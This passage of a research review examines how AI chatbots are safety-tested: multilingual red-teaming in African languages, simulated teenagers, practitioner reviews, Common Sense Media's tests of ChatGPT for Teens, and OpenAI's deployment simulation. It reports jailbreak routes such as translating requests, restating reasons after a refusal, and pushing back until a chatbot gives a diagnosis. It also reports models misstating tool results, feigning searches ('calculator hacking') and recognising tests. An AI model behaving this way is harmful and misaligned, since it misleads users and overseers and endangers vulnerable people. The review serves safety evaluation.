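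The choice of judge mattered much more. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, gave success rates four to five times lower than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge that Singhania and colleagues preferred. The researchers read some of the conversations and concluded that Llama Guard was missing real failures. Gaikwad used a smaller version of the same model, so the clean English result may be partly due to the judge missing failures. Both judges that Singhania and colleagues tried found more failures in languages with non-Latin scripts, which supports the direction of Gaikwad's result but not its size.

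### When a model does not understand

The results for Yoruba change when people judge the replies. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 openly harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws on English and Nigerian languages. They adapted 172 of the requests from existing benchmarks and wrote 228 to cover situations particular to Nigeria. Two native speakers per language judged a sample of about 120 replies for each model in each language, noting whether each reply was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

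The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful reply | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 21% | 34% | 82% |
| | Yoruba | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| | Pidgin | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| | Pidgin | 37% | 23% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
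| | Pidgin | 67% | 12% | 98% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the model Gaikwad used, gave far fewer harmful replies in Yoruba than in English, the opposite of what Gaikwad found. This was because it understood only 8 per cent of the Yoruba requests, not because it was cautious. The annotators counted slightly more of its replies as harmful than as showing understanding, perhaps because it sometimes repeated a request word for word, including any insults in it.

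The same version of Llama had failure rates in English of 0 per cent in Gaikwad's test, 27 per cent in the five-turn conversations of Singhania and colleagues, and 34 per cent here. The three tests used different requests, conversation lengths and judges, so each rate means little outside the test that produced it, though comparing languages within one test can still be useful to a developer.

The fault was different in GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which refused almost half of the harmful requests in English but almost none in Yoruba. It understood most of the Yoruba requests and complied with them, and it gave more than twice as many harmful replies as in English. Its safety training had not carried over to Yoruba as well as its ability to follow requests.

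The scores for understanding are imperfect. The table shows GPT-4o Mini understanding Yoruba better than English, which is unlikely. The model refused 47 per cent of the English requests, and the annotators may have counted many of those refusals as failures to understand. Llama's Yoruba score does not have this problem, because Llama refused nothing.

A test that counted only harmful replies would make the weakest models look safest. Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful replies to 1 per cent of the Yoruba requests, the lowest rate of the six models, but it understood only 8 per cent of them. In Pidgin it understood 87 per cent of the requests and gave harmful replies to 28 per cent, more than twice its English rate of 13 per cent. If a later version understands Yoruba as well as Qwen3 understands Pidgin, it may give harmful replies more often, and a developer that had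 relied on the 1 per cent figure would be unprepared.

Adding languages to a model's training does not guarantee safety either. Aya 101, from the Canadian company Cohere, covers 101 languages, including Yoruba, but it understood only 28 per cent of the Yoruba requests. It also had the highest rate of harmful replies in English, at 60 per cent. Anyanwu and colleagues cite research on Singapore's less widely supported languages in which multilingual models sometimes produced more toxic text than general ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything and kept its harmful replies at 13 per cent or below in all three languages, but the study cannot show which of Google's training choices were responsible.

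A shortage of testers explains little of this. Gaikwad cites a 2023 study in which researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time by translating harmful requests, so the weakness has been public for about three years. An English-speaking developer with translation software could have discovered that GPT-4o Mini almost stops refusing in Yoruba. To fix that, the developer has to change how it trains the model. Native speakers contributed a different finding, that Llama gave few harmful replies because it did not understand the requests.

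Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that distinction in *TukaBench* and applied it to newer models. Their benchmark covers seven African languages, including Yoruba, Swahili and Amharic. They used GPT-4.1 to label each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer or a "deflection", which neither refuses nor does what the user asked. GPT-3.5's refusals fell from 56 per cent in English to 18 per cent in the African languages. But its harmful answers stayed almost level, at 40 and 38 per cent, because deflections rose from 4 to 44 per cent.

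The newer models did not all change in the same way. Harmful answers rose from 6 to 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from 14 to 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They fell from 23 to 9 per cent for xAI's Grok-4, while its refusals increased. A developer therefore cannot assume that its model has the same weakness as a competitor's.

Akinode and colleagues asked native speakers to check 1,500 of the replies, with three labelling each one. GPT-4.1's labels matched theirs less often in languages with less training text and in scripts that models handle less well. The automated judge is therefore least reliable in the languages where an English-speaking developer is least able to notice its mistakes. A few native speakers could check a sample and tell the developer how far to trust it.

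### What local testers add to a translation

Testers who know a place can also choose different things to ask. Akinode and colleagues separated this effect from that of language by preparing several kinds of prompt. For one, they translated 100 harmful requests from an American benchmark without changing the setting. For another, native speakers moved the same requests to an African setting before translating them. Models refused the relocated requests least often, which suggests that local knowledge adds to the effect of translation.

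The comparison is imperfect because the adaptation added detail and sometimes changed the request itself. One original request was for a guide to cheating in online exams. The adapted version was about which tactics schools use to cheat in two national examinations in Uganda. A journalist might ask the second question, and a model might answer it for that reason, regardless of its knowledge of Ugandan schools. To isolate the effect of the setting, the researchers would also need an English request about the tactics American schools use to cheat.

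The benchmark also includes 343 new requests written by people in Nigeria, who were not shown the American benchmark so that it would not influence them. The requests cover topics such as local government and regional conflict. The researchers then deliberately made the set harder by removing requests that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, so a low refusal rate on the remaining requests would not prove that Nigerian writers are better at attacking models than American ones.

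Ordinary users also mix languages. Many people in Nigeria switch between Yoruba and English within a sentence, so a faithful Yoruba translation of an English prompt will not look like their messages. Anyanwu and colleagues cite a study of ten models in which prompts that mixed languages succeeded nearly 47 per cent more often than English ones. Producing such prompts for TukaBench still required native speakers, but they supplied only three examples for each language. A language model imitated these examples, and people corrected the results.

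Gaikwad also relies on UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that began with questions from 155 African experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used it to test models as safety filters, which check whether an assistant broke a written policy in a conversation with a user. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of violations it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

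Seven general-purpose models scored between 94 and 99 when the policy and conversation were both in English. They scored between 69 and 88 when only the conversation was in an African language, and between 65 and 81 when the policy was too. One specialised filter, NeMoGuard, fell from 37 to 1. PolyGuard, a filter built for many languages, scored slightly higher in the African languages (61) than in English (58).

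This is strong evidence that English results overstate how well these filters work in other languages, but weaker evidence for the value of local testers. The English conversations were also based on the African experts' questions, and the general-purpose models handled them almost perfectly. Their scores dropped only when the language changed, so the cultural content does not seem to have caused the drop. Machine translation may also account for some of it. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded translations with low automatic quality scores, but native speakers checked samples of 20 items in only four languages.

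Some of what the experts contributed may also have been lost before it reached the filters. They wrote the questions, but GPT-5 wrote the policies and two other models wrote the conversations. A language model that expands a question about Malawi into a five-turn conversation can use only its own information about Malawi, and it may leave out details that would have caused errors in another model. A fairer test of the experts would let them talk to the assistant themselves.

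Their questions still show what local knowledge can add. The questions came from the *Amplify Initiative* (2025), in which Makerere University in Uganda and Google Research worked with researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. The project trained 259 experts, who wrote their questions in an app that warned them when one was too similar to those already collected. One question describes a belief among some young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the effects of smoking, and asks whether a public campaign should address it. An outsider fluent in Yoruba might never have heard of this belief. The question is harmless, but it gives a developer reason to check whether its assistant would correct a smoker who holds the belief.

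Anyanwu and colleagues describe an exercise in Nigeria and Ghana in which local people tested image generators and found problems that Western safety frameworks had not been designed to detect. Gaikwad's argument predicts this kind of result, but showing that local people were necessary would require giving outsiders the same task and comparing what the two groups found.

Some cultural failures may not be visible to any individual tester. Gaikwad cites an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States used an AI writing assistant. The assistant pushed their writing towards Western styles and helped the Americans more. A tester in Delhi or Chicago might see nothing wrong with her own draft, because the fault appears only when someone compares many people's writing with and without the assistant.

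A better test of local knowledge would recruit outsiders who speak the language fluently. Yoruba speakers living in Nigeria and Yoruba speakers who grew up in Britain could test the same model for the same number of hours, choosing for themselves what to ask. Annotators from both backgrounds would judge every conversation without knowing who wrote it. If the groups found the same kinds of failure, a developer could recruit Yoruba speakers wherever they live. If each group found failures the other missed, language skill alone would not be enough. Counting distinct failures instead of successful attacks would also answer the question that STAR's success rates left open.

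## Whether adults and simulated users can stand in for teenagers and people in crisis

A developer can hire Yoruba speakers to test an assistant, but it is much harder to justify asking a 14-year-old to discuss self-harm with an untested one, or asking an adult in crisis to test one. Developers and researchers therefore use stand-ins, which are adults, experts or programs that play the part of such users. A researcher may open an account as a 13-year-old, a psychiatrist may write messages that a patient might send, or a language model may act as a simulated user by writing the human side of the conversation.

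In August 2025, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by posing as vulnerable teenagers, including 13-year-olds. They classified more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. When ChatGPT refused a request, they could easily get an answer by giving a different reason for asking. Like other red teaming, the test did not measure how often the safeguards failed for real 13-year-olds, who might ask less directly or give up sooner.

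Suppose a 15-year-old who is thinking about suicide asks an assistant to help her get out of a friend's birthday party. Two nights later she asks who would look after a cat if its owner went away for good. An adult who plays her in an hour-long test will probably mention suicide, because that is what the test is about. The assistant may answer the adult well and still miss the girl's hints.

The table lists this and four other things a stand-in may get wrong.

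| Feature | How a stand-in may differ from a user | Evidence that the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | An adult spells out a feeling that a teenager would put in slang or a single word. | The same request gets a different reply in each wording. |
| Gradual or indirect disclosure | A tester states the danger at once, but a user hints at it over several nights. | The assistant responds to the plain statement and misses the hints. |
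| Persistence | A tester stops after one refusal, or keeps asking because the instructions say so. | Replies get worse when the user keeps asking, and real users do keep asking. |
| Emotional stake | Nobody in the test has to live with the answer. | People in distress read, ignore or follow a reply in ways that calm testers do not predict. |
| Account history | A tester opens a new account, but a user may have months of conversations. | The same message gets a different reply, or sets off a different alert, on new and old accounts. |

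A simulation can measure how an assistant's replies change when the user behaves differently, but not how common each behavior is among real users.

### Building a simulated teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of disclosure and persistence with simulated users aged 13 to 17. The team, from the company Vals AI and Stanford University, worked with 12 American clinicians. Seven had answered a public advertisement and completed a paid trial, and five came through earlier research. The clinicians had between 2 and 26 years of experience, in settings that included schools, hospitals and private practice.

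The clinicians wrote 106 scenarios. Each includes the teenager's age and circumstances, an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later, and a description of a safe reply. Some scenarios are based on one real case, some combine several cases, and others are invented but plausible. A second clinician checked that the age, wording and level of risk sounded realistic.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then played the teenager. It followed the clinician's outline but wrote each message in response to the chatbot's last reply. It was told to keep its texts short and casual. Conversations ran for up to 20 exchanges.

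Mock and colleagues used matched branches to isolate the effect of the teenager's behaviour. When a chatbot suggests telling a parent, for example, the program copies the conversation, and the teenager agrees in one copy and declines in the other. Everything before the split is identical, so a consistent difference in the later replies across many pairs must come from the teenager's answer.

The branches varied three kinds of behaviour by the teenager. When the chatbot asked about something she had not shared, she could say it plainly, share part of it, deflect or deny it. She could accept or decline an offer of help. When the chatbot refused a request, she could accept the refusal, rephrase the request or push back with emotional pressure.

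These choices turned the 106 scenarios into 983 variants. Mock and colleagues ran the variants on 18 chatbots, two of which were the same Meta model at different reasoning settings. They ran each chatbot with and without an added system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt gave the user's age as between 13 and 17 and instructed the model to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people. The runs produced 32,555 conversations in total.

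Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored each conversation against 22 criteria that the clinicians had helped write. On 30 conversations that clinicians had also scored, its answers matched the majority of clinicians 91 per cent of the time, but most of those answers were only about whether a criterion applied. For the 58 cases in which Sonnet and the clinicians both rated a reply, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66, which is moderate agreement. The clinicians agreed less with one another, with an alpha of 0.55 across all their answers. Sonnet was also one of the chatbots being tested, so it graded its own replies.

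Before the main experiment, four clinicians rated how realistic the simulated teenagers were. They read ten conversations, half with Terra as the teenager and half with GPT-5.4 Mini, without knowing which model was playing the role. Terra received seven ratings of "very realistic" and five of "mostly realistic". GPT-5.4 Mini received four of "very realistic", seven of "mostly realistic" and one of "mixed". Chance could easily produce a difference this small, so the ratings are weak grounds for preferring Terra.

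The clinicians also knew that every conversation was simulated and had no real ones to compare them with, so they were judging whether the messages matched their idea of how a teenager texts. Clinicians hear teenagers talk in appointments but may rarely see what they type to a chatbot.

No teenager took part, and Mock and colleagues acknowledge that adolescents did not check the replies. Young people influenced the work only through earlier research on the risks they saw in AI, which the team used to write some of the criteria.

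### How the chatbots failed

The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the applicable criteria without the added prompt and 24.9 per cent with it. Every chatbot did better with the prompt, but all still failed some criteria. Without it, failure rates ranged from 14.0 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any branch of a scenario, and the average scenario has about nine variants. When they compared teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9 and 23.7 per cent respectively.

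The prompt worked best on behaviour it mentioned. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26 to 5 per cent. But many of the improved replies only partly met the criterion.

The prompt did not help chatbots notice danger that the teenager only implied. The failure rate stayed at 52 per cent for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk and close to 75 per cent for responding properly to self-harm. The self-harm criterion required the chatbot to ask about injury and suicidal intent and gave no partial credit, so a kind reply that gave a helpline number but asked nothing could fail.

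Nine of the chatbots recorded their reasoning before replying, which gives some idea of why they missed hints. When the teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the chatbots treated it as a safety concern in their reasoning 69 per cent of the time. That rose to 79 per cent after a partial disclosure and 89 per cent after a full one. In most of the missed cases, the chatbots mentioned the detail in their reasoning but didn't connect it to any danger. A stand-in who states the danger plainly therefore gives the chatbot an easier test.

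Persistence also mattered. The next table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose when the teenager pushed back against a limit.

| Boundary | Rise without the prompt | Rise with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Mental health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Medical diagnosis | 7.3 | 4.5 |

In one published conversation, a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder. The chatbot first says that it cannot diagnose anyone, and a tester who stopped there would have recorded a success. But the teenager keeps asking and complains of being sent away, and the chatbot eventually answers that the disorder is likely.

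A real 16-year-old might also have accepted the chatbot's limit. Suppose a chatbot gives a diagnosis in 40 per cent of conversations when the teenager accepts its limit, and in 51.8 per cent when she pushes back. If *s* is the share of teenagers who push back, the overall rate is 40 + 11.8*s* per cent. The rate is 41.2 per cent if one teenager in ten pushes back and 50.6 per cent if nine in ten do. The simulation provides the 11.8-point difference but not *s*, though a developer would have a serious problem at either end of this range.

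Declining outside help had a larger effect on emotional dependence, where it raised failures by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it. A developer can therefore use matched branches to check whether a fix works on a particular kind of user, even before it knows how common such users are.

The simulations leave out account history. Mock and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces, so the tests did not include features of the finished products, such as parental alerts. Twenty exchanges also cannot reproduce months of use. Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* describes earlier tests by Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory in which performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. Short simulations may therefore miss some of the worst failures.

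### How simulated users differ from real ones

Clinicians can judge whether a simulated conversation looks plausible, but not whether a large set of them covers the range of real behaviour. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured that coverage for adults' everyday tasks. They took 5,000 English conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each one, a language model summarised what the user wanted, and a simulated user then pursued the same goal in a new conversation.

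Another model described how the user behaved in every real and simulated conversation. The descriptions covered how the user made requests, gave background, reacted to replies and expressed themselves, and the purpose of each message, such as asking or confirming. Software converted these descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If simulated users behaved like real ones, each cluster would contain about the same share of the real conversations as of the simulated ones.

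Mehri and colleagues summarised the differences with a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ P(c) ln[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) ln[Q(c) / M(c)]

P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, and M(c) is the average of the two. The result is zero if the two shares are equal in every cluster and about 0.69 if no cluster contains both kinds of conversation.

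To measure how much real users differ from one another, the researchers matched each conversation with one by someone else who had a similar goal. The divergence was 0.028 for code and 0.020 for writing, roughly what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. Simulated users diverged from real users much more. Of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest on code, at 0.246. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users, came closest on writing, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations, which may have improved its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.466 on writing.

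A simple classifier could tell real from simulated users in 91 to 99.6 per cent of cases, depending on the simulator. The clusters also made sense to people. When 15 annotators saw three descriptions, two from the same cluster, they picked the odd one out 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

Simulated and real users differed partly in politeness. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced the terse messages and blunt orders that real users sent, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom expressed. A simulator that writes this way could make a crisis test easier for the assistant, because a person who thanks it and answers its questions gives it more to respond to than one who types "idk".

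Larger simulators were not consistently better. Combining several simulators also helps only a little, because many of them are very similar. For example, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on code only from 0.246 to 0.226.

These simulators did not include Terra, and none of them played a teenager or a person in crisis. Terra had detailed profiles and instructions to write briefly, so it may have avoided some of their faults. But the clinicians in SAFE-Teen rated conversations one at a time, so they could have missed faults that only show across many conversations. A hundred simulated teenagers could each seem realistic and still all answer the chatbot's questions, when many real ones would change the subject or close the app. To check for this, researchers would need to compare the simulated conversations with a large set of real ones from teenagers.

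### What child safety practitioners add

People who work with children can recognise some failures that neither a simulated user nor an ordinary adult would notice. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in July and August 2025, many of them social workers, therapists, counsellors or psychologists. Each practitioner read two or three messages from an imaginary young person in difficulty, with two chatbot replies to each message.

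Cha and colleagues were responding to weaknesses in existing tests of child safety. They argue that the prompts in some of these tests sound like an adult trying to break a chatbot rather than a child asking for help. Many tests also count a refusal as a safe reply, but the practitioners thought a refusal could harm a child who already finds it hard to ask for help. One said it would confirm a lonely student's belief that "you can never reach out for any type of support".

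In one scenario, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A reply that only suggests gifts is inoffensive and answers her question, but it does not address the possibility that an adult is abusing her. Practitioners found such a reply alarming. They also objected to replies that told a hungry child to talk to a parent, because the parent's addiction might be the reason there was no food.

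Some of their criticisms concerned how a child would react to good advice. One practitioner thought that a child who did not see her relationship as abusive would never phone a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name. Another comment was that a child might keep quiet after learning that school staff must report what they hear. Researchers cannot test either prediction with a simulated teenager, because it cannot call a helpline and has no family to protect.

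The practitioners are stand-ins too, and they disagreed on some points, such as how specific a chatbot's advice should be. They know the young people who reach them, but McBain and colleagues found that most young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, so practitioners may have little experience of how those users behave. Parents are not an obvious substitute, because they can want different things from an AI system than their children do, especially on privacy.

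The study also has some of the limits that it criticises. A language model drafted 100 scenarios from documented cases of harm to children and other research, and the researchers chose 12. Each scenario stopped after the young person's first message and two alternative replies. Many practitioners wanted the chatbot to ask questions before giving advice, but with a single exchange they could not see what would happen if the child refused to answer. Cha and colleagues present the scenarios as a way to draw out expert judgement, not as a sample of how children use chatbots. The scenarios are more useful for deciding what a good reply looks like than for measuring how often chatbots give one.

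### Adults testing ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, the non-profit that criticised the teen version of ChatGPT in October 2026, tested the finished product. Its staff test by "simulating the way young people actually use" AI, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the non-profit's Youth AI Safety Institute, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

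Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the August launch and half after it. All came from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most accounts were registered with an age between 13 and 17, and adult testers wrote as if they were teenagers.

The test of crisis replies used 390 mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a helpline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT gave such a resource in 74 per cent of these cases after the launch, compared with 77 per cent before it.

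Some features of the replies changed more than the average did. The share that named a crisis helpline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, but the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. Before the launch, almost every reply contained a question, often to check on the user's safety. Afterwards, only 13 per cent did, a change that the practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed would probably have disliked. However, the reviewers judged many of the crisis replies clinically sound.

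Common Sense Media sent the same prompts both times, so the comparison doesn't depend on how closely those prompts resemble real teenagers' messages. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the summer, so the teen version may not have caused the differences.

### The dispute over parental alerts

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to their teenagers', as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced. If a teenager's conversations suggest serious danger, OpenAI's staff review the case before the company alerts the parent. OpenAI told Engadget that it aims to send the alert within an hour.

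To test this feature, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent account. Testers played four characters, aged 13 to 17, in crises that involved suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit statements of danger, but none led to an alert.

Testers did receive four alerts during the broader tests, from two accounts with longer histories. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks and received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from a different account and received two alerts, each within an hour of tests on the relevant topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a single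 conversation is.

OpenAI objected that accounts take about three hours to link fully. It told Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the accounts were fully linked, in which case the results would not show whether alerts work as designed. OpenAI told Common Sense Media about the delay when reviewing a draft of the report, and updated its own help page afterwards. It also told Engadget that a technical problem may have delayed messages.

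Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that "several" had passed the activation period and still produced no alert. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, before testing, the institute confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features had fully launched.

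OpenAI's objection applies only to the accounts that had not finished linking. If "several" means five, five conversations without an alert are compatible with a system that sends alerts in up to 45 per cent of such conversations, but not with a reliable one, unless a single technical fault affected all five. Two of the four characters had eating disorders, and alerts for those began only on 10 September, so earlier conversations about eating disorders don't test the new feature.

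Common Sense Media's explanation is also uncertain. The accounts that produced alerts had more history than the new ones, but they had also been linked for longer, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. The dates add to the doubt, because the tests after the launch began on 25 August and Common Sense Media dates one alert to 28 August. Unless testers had used that account earlier, it had only about three days of history. However, a three-hour activation period cannot explain an alert that arrived three days late.

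A better test would link every account at least a day in advance. Half the accounts would have a history of weeks of homework questions, and the other half weeks of sensitive conversations. Testers would then send the same messages from every account. If only the accounts with sensitive histories produced alerts, Common Sense Media would be right about the cause.

In this dispute, the state of the testers' accounts matters more than what they typed. In the August 2025 test, the safeguard was mostly in ChatGPT's reply, so a researcher could test it with little more than a plausible message and a false age. An alert also depends on when a parent linked the accounts, what the company's software has flagged and whether an employee has reviewed it. A stand-in for a teenager has to reproduce these conditions as well as the teenager's words.

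Neither kind of test account closely resembled a typical teenager's. The new accounts had no chat history, and the older ones contained hundreds of messages about a dozen or more conditions, which few teenagers would send. Common Sense Media worries most about a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions a crisis for the first time, but it didn't test an account like that. Some real teenagers' accounts are new, though, and a worried parent may link one and expect it to work that night.

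Adults posing as teenagers may also be a poor test of age checks. Common Sense Media sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning lockers, puberty and middle school, and none of the accounts switched to the teen version. But OpenAI's system estimates age from signals such as how and when someone uses the account, so it might have correctly identified the testers as adults.

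That excuse is weaker when the user says she is 13, as the testers did. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but did not switch the account. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* reports that OpenAI says it needs more than such a statement to decide a user's age. To find out how many real teenagers the system misses, OpenAI would need users whose ages it had confirmed another way.

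### Which results survive an unrealistic stand-in

Even an unrealistic stand-in can prove that a failure is possible. If a chatbot tells a simulated 16-year-old that she probably has a disorder, it can tell a real one the same thing. The proof is strongest when the stand-in makes the task easier than a real user would, because an assistant that misses an explicit statement of danger will probably also miss a hint. Good results are weaker evidence about real users, since an assistant that recognizes the explicit statement may still miss the hint.

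Developers can also use stand-ins to compare two versions of an assistant, because both versions receive the same messages. But the versions may differ most in how they respond to messages that no stand-in sends. A developer that tunes its assistant to polite, talkative simulated users may see steady improvement in its tests while the assistant gets no better with silent or hostile people. Mehri and colleagues cite earlier research in which tests with simulated users poorly predicted how well a system performed with real ones.

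Results from stand-ins don't show how often the same thing happens to real users. Common Sense Media found fewer helplines in the replies to its prompts. But OpenAI, responding to the October report, said its combined data showed more helpline information reaching users under 18 over the period of the tests, according to The News International.

Both could be right. The number of helplines that OpenAI displays can rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT when school starts, or because more of them mention suicide. Common Sense Media kept its messages the same, but its overall result depends on how many prompts it included for each of 13 conditions, and that mix differs from the one teenagers bring. The share of replies with a helpline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression prompts but rose from 4 to 58 per cent on substance use prompts. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the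 share of teenagers' conversations with signs of crisis in which ChatGPT gave a helpline, before and after the launch.

Even that figure would not show whether anyone called. A clinician can predict how a frightened teenager will take a reply, and a model can write what the teenager might type next, but neither faces the teenager's decision about what to do after closing the app.

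## Testing on real conversations instead of recruiting testers

A developer that already has its users' messages can test a new model without recruiting people to imitate those users. Before replacing the model behind an assistant, it can take conversations people had with the old model and have the new one write the next reply. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has already used the results when deciding on fixes and releases.

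### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations, then picks users' messages from them at random. It cuts off each conversation after the chosen message, and the unreleased model writes the next reply, which the user never sees.

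Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure not yet on the company's list, and the team adds any that turn up. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels each reply according to fixed instructions, and the share of replies with a given failure is the forecast rate for that failure. After release, the team applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the actual rate with the forecast.

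Suppose one of the chosen messages came from the woman who wanted help apologising to her husband. No tester would have to imagine her situation, because she described it to the assistant herself. But a program now does the annotator's job, and it may judge the polite letter harmless. The 20 failures that Williams and colleagues tracked include abusive language, help with crimes, invented facts and encouraging a user to depend on the assistant, and none clearly covers the letter. The audit for unlisted failures might not catch it either, since OpenAI has used it only to look for new "misaligned" behaviour, such as deceiving the user.

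A model is also less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test and behave unusually well. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It classed as tests 99 to 100 per cent of conversations from existing tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. The existing tests were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and staged temptations to cheat, so the experiment does not show whether a model would also recognise a human red teamer.

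### How accurate the forecasts were

The evaluation used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For the earlier models, Williams and colleagues worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts before its release in March 2026. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes.

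The table compares some of the April forecasts with what happened, in failures per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
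| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it underestimated the rate of emotional reliance, the failure that may matter most to a lonely user, by a factor of three, and the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. For both failures, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate.

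Williams and colleagues also compared deployment simulation with the "challenging prompts" that OpenAI uses in its safety reports. These are real conversations that the company selected because earlier models handled them badly. When the actual rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for the challenging prompts.

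Those percentages represent 12 and 7 out of just 13 cases, because the comparison covers only failures for which OpenAI had challenging prompts. Three of the six cases the challenging prompts got wrong concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict whether the failure rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. None of the 13 cases involved self-harm, delusions or emotional reliance, so the 92 per cent is weak evidence of how well deployment simulation works for users in crisis. Across all the tracked failures whose rates changed that much, deployment simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

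Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer on 11 of the 20 failures, but their average score, on a measure the researchers had chosen in advance, was no better. Eight of those 11 were among the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and three were among the other nine. Developers cannot use this pattern to decide which forecasts to trust, because they learn which rates changed only after release. Assuming no change is also bound to do badly on failures selected because their rates changed.

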